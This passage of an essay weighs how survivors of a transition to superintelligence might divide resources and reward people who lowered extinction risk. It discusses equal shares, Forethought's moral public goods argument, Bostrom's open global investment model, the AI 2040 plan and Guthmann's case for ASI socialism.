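If rewards exist only to influence people's decisions, survivors have no direct reason to pay someone like Arkhipov, who acted before anyone had promised him anything. Paying him might still make later promises more credible, because it would show that people remember. Most survivors would probably feel they owed him something anyway. That feeling may be more reliable than an argument from decision theory, but it would also lead people to reward a lucky gambler.

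### The case for equal shares

Hubinger worried that people rewarded for past good works might not do any more good in future. Someone given a galaxy's worth of resources for saving the world could spend them on monuments to herself. Survivors could reduce this problem by giving comfort, honours and security instead of power over other people. Those rewards would satisfy someone who wants a better life but do little for someone who wants to shape the future.

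In the same thread, Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematical theory of AI safety, defended an equal division among living people. Hubinger had complained that it would impose the values of the present on everyone born later. Kosoy replied that people naturally want to pursue their own values, and that those who want resources to go wherever they do most good should use their own shares for that. If they demanded that she contribute too, she would have a reason to stop cooperating with them. She also doubted that people would race to create like-minded children before the division, because they would have too little time, and she thought they could agree not to.

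Another participant argued that if Kosoy didn't know whether she would be born early or late, she would not want the early people to get everything. Kosoy saw no reason to adopt that perspective, because later people might differ from present ones in important ways. She added that if there was a good argument for helping them, an AI acting on her behalf would find it, so she didn't need to commit herself in advance.

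Kosoy's position leaves some room for expected-value rewards. In the earlier calculation, a selfish person would promise up to a quarter of her share if this raised her chance of survival from 15% to 20%. She would be paying for her own safety rather than for somebody else's morality. Everyone could therefore start with an equal share and give part of it to reward the people who kept them alive. But this argument justifies only rewards that improve the odds of survival, so a gambler who makes survival less likely would get nothing.

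Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives another reason to spread resources widely. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, and each values private projects, such as simulations of themselves, a thousand times as much as things that everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Acting alone, each person spends everything on private projects. But if they all agree to spend everything on what everyone values, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to them, and is 1,000 times better off.

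In a more detailed example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion and value their private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared ones. The shared projects get nothing if one person owns everything, or if everyone has an equal share but acts alone. If people with equal shares coordinate, the shared projects get $99 trillion. Forethought thinks taxation is the most practical way to achieve this, because each person would prefer the others to contribute.

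Large rewards would weaken support for such a tax. Suppose everyone must contribute the same fraction of their wealth. If a person owns a share a of all resources, each dollar she pays raises 1/a dollars in total. She gains only if she values a dollar for her private projects less than 1/a times as much as a dollar for what the tax funds. At Forethought's ratio of 5 billion, anyone who owns more than twice the average share would prefer not to have the tax. At a ratio of one million, she would support it until she owned 10,000 times the average share.

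This argument applies more to very large rewards than to rewards in general. Someone who received 1% of everything would oppose the tax in either example, but the programmer would not notice the difference that $333,000 made. Forethought also warns that its results depend on what people want. For instance, some people might spend a fixed fraction of their income on shared projects regardless of how many others joined in, which would weaken the case for equality.

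### Recent plans for dividing the wealth

Most recent plans say much more about ownership than about rewarding people who reduce the danger. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that corporations should develop advanced AI, with shareholders from all over the world and stronger protection against seizure of property. People already understand shares and courts already enforce them, so investors might trust this plan more than a promise from unknown survivors. But shares reward investment whether or not it made humanity safer. One critic found it hard to accept that the founders and early investors of AI companies, who in the critic's view had increased the risk of extinction, should own more of the universe.

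*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, aims to spread power across more companies and countries and to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. A commenter on Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026) says the plan would give everyone an equal share of space and let them sell it. Each person would very roughly get a star in the Milky Way, a galaxy, and an Earth-sized part of a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

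*contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* raises the concern that people would sell these slices to whoever was already rich. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply, which left a few people in control within a decade. The paper favors banning sales of the resources that determine how long people can live. A galaxy could support a person's life, or a simulation of it, for an enormous time, and a thousand galaxies could do so about a thousand times as long.

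If that is true, results-based rewards paid in galaxies could be very dangerous. Under Jones's 7 − 1/c formula, the company head soon has enough luxury, but she may never have enough years of life. Suppose the survivors adopt a simple version of the plan for altruists that the critic describes, giving 10% of all resources to the most helpful 1% of people and dividing the rest equally among everyone. Each helper would have about 12 times as much as an ordinary survivor. If the company head valued every extra year equally and expected a success to put her among the helpers, she would launch with a 1.3% chance of saving the world, even though her rival had a 15% chance.

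Guthmann would go further and give the state control of all capital just before superintelligence arrives, then let an AI provide roughly equal lives for everyone. He argues that society now tolerates inequality because the prospect of wealth encourages people to work and invent. Once AI does the work, people will need much less encouragement, and society will be rich enough to accept a lot of inefficiency. A commenter replied that this sounded like enlightened despotism under a ruler nobody could challenge.

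Guthmann's argument about incentives applies to work done after superintelligence arrives, but not to decisions about how carefully to build it. A society could therefore no longer need unequal pay and still have a reason to keep its promises to the people who made it possible.

Survivors could divide resources over several rounds. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* says the scenario's writers consider distributing 10% immediately, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. It favors several rounds because people could correct mistakes between them. Assessors of expected-value rewards would also have a century to study the records before making the largest payments. Survivors would have a reason to keep their word if anyone who refused to pay helpers in one round lost their share of the next. But someone would have to enforce that rule, and a programmer who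 expected to wait a century for payment might reasonably ask for her $50,000 now.
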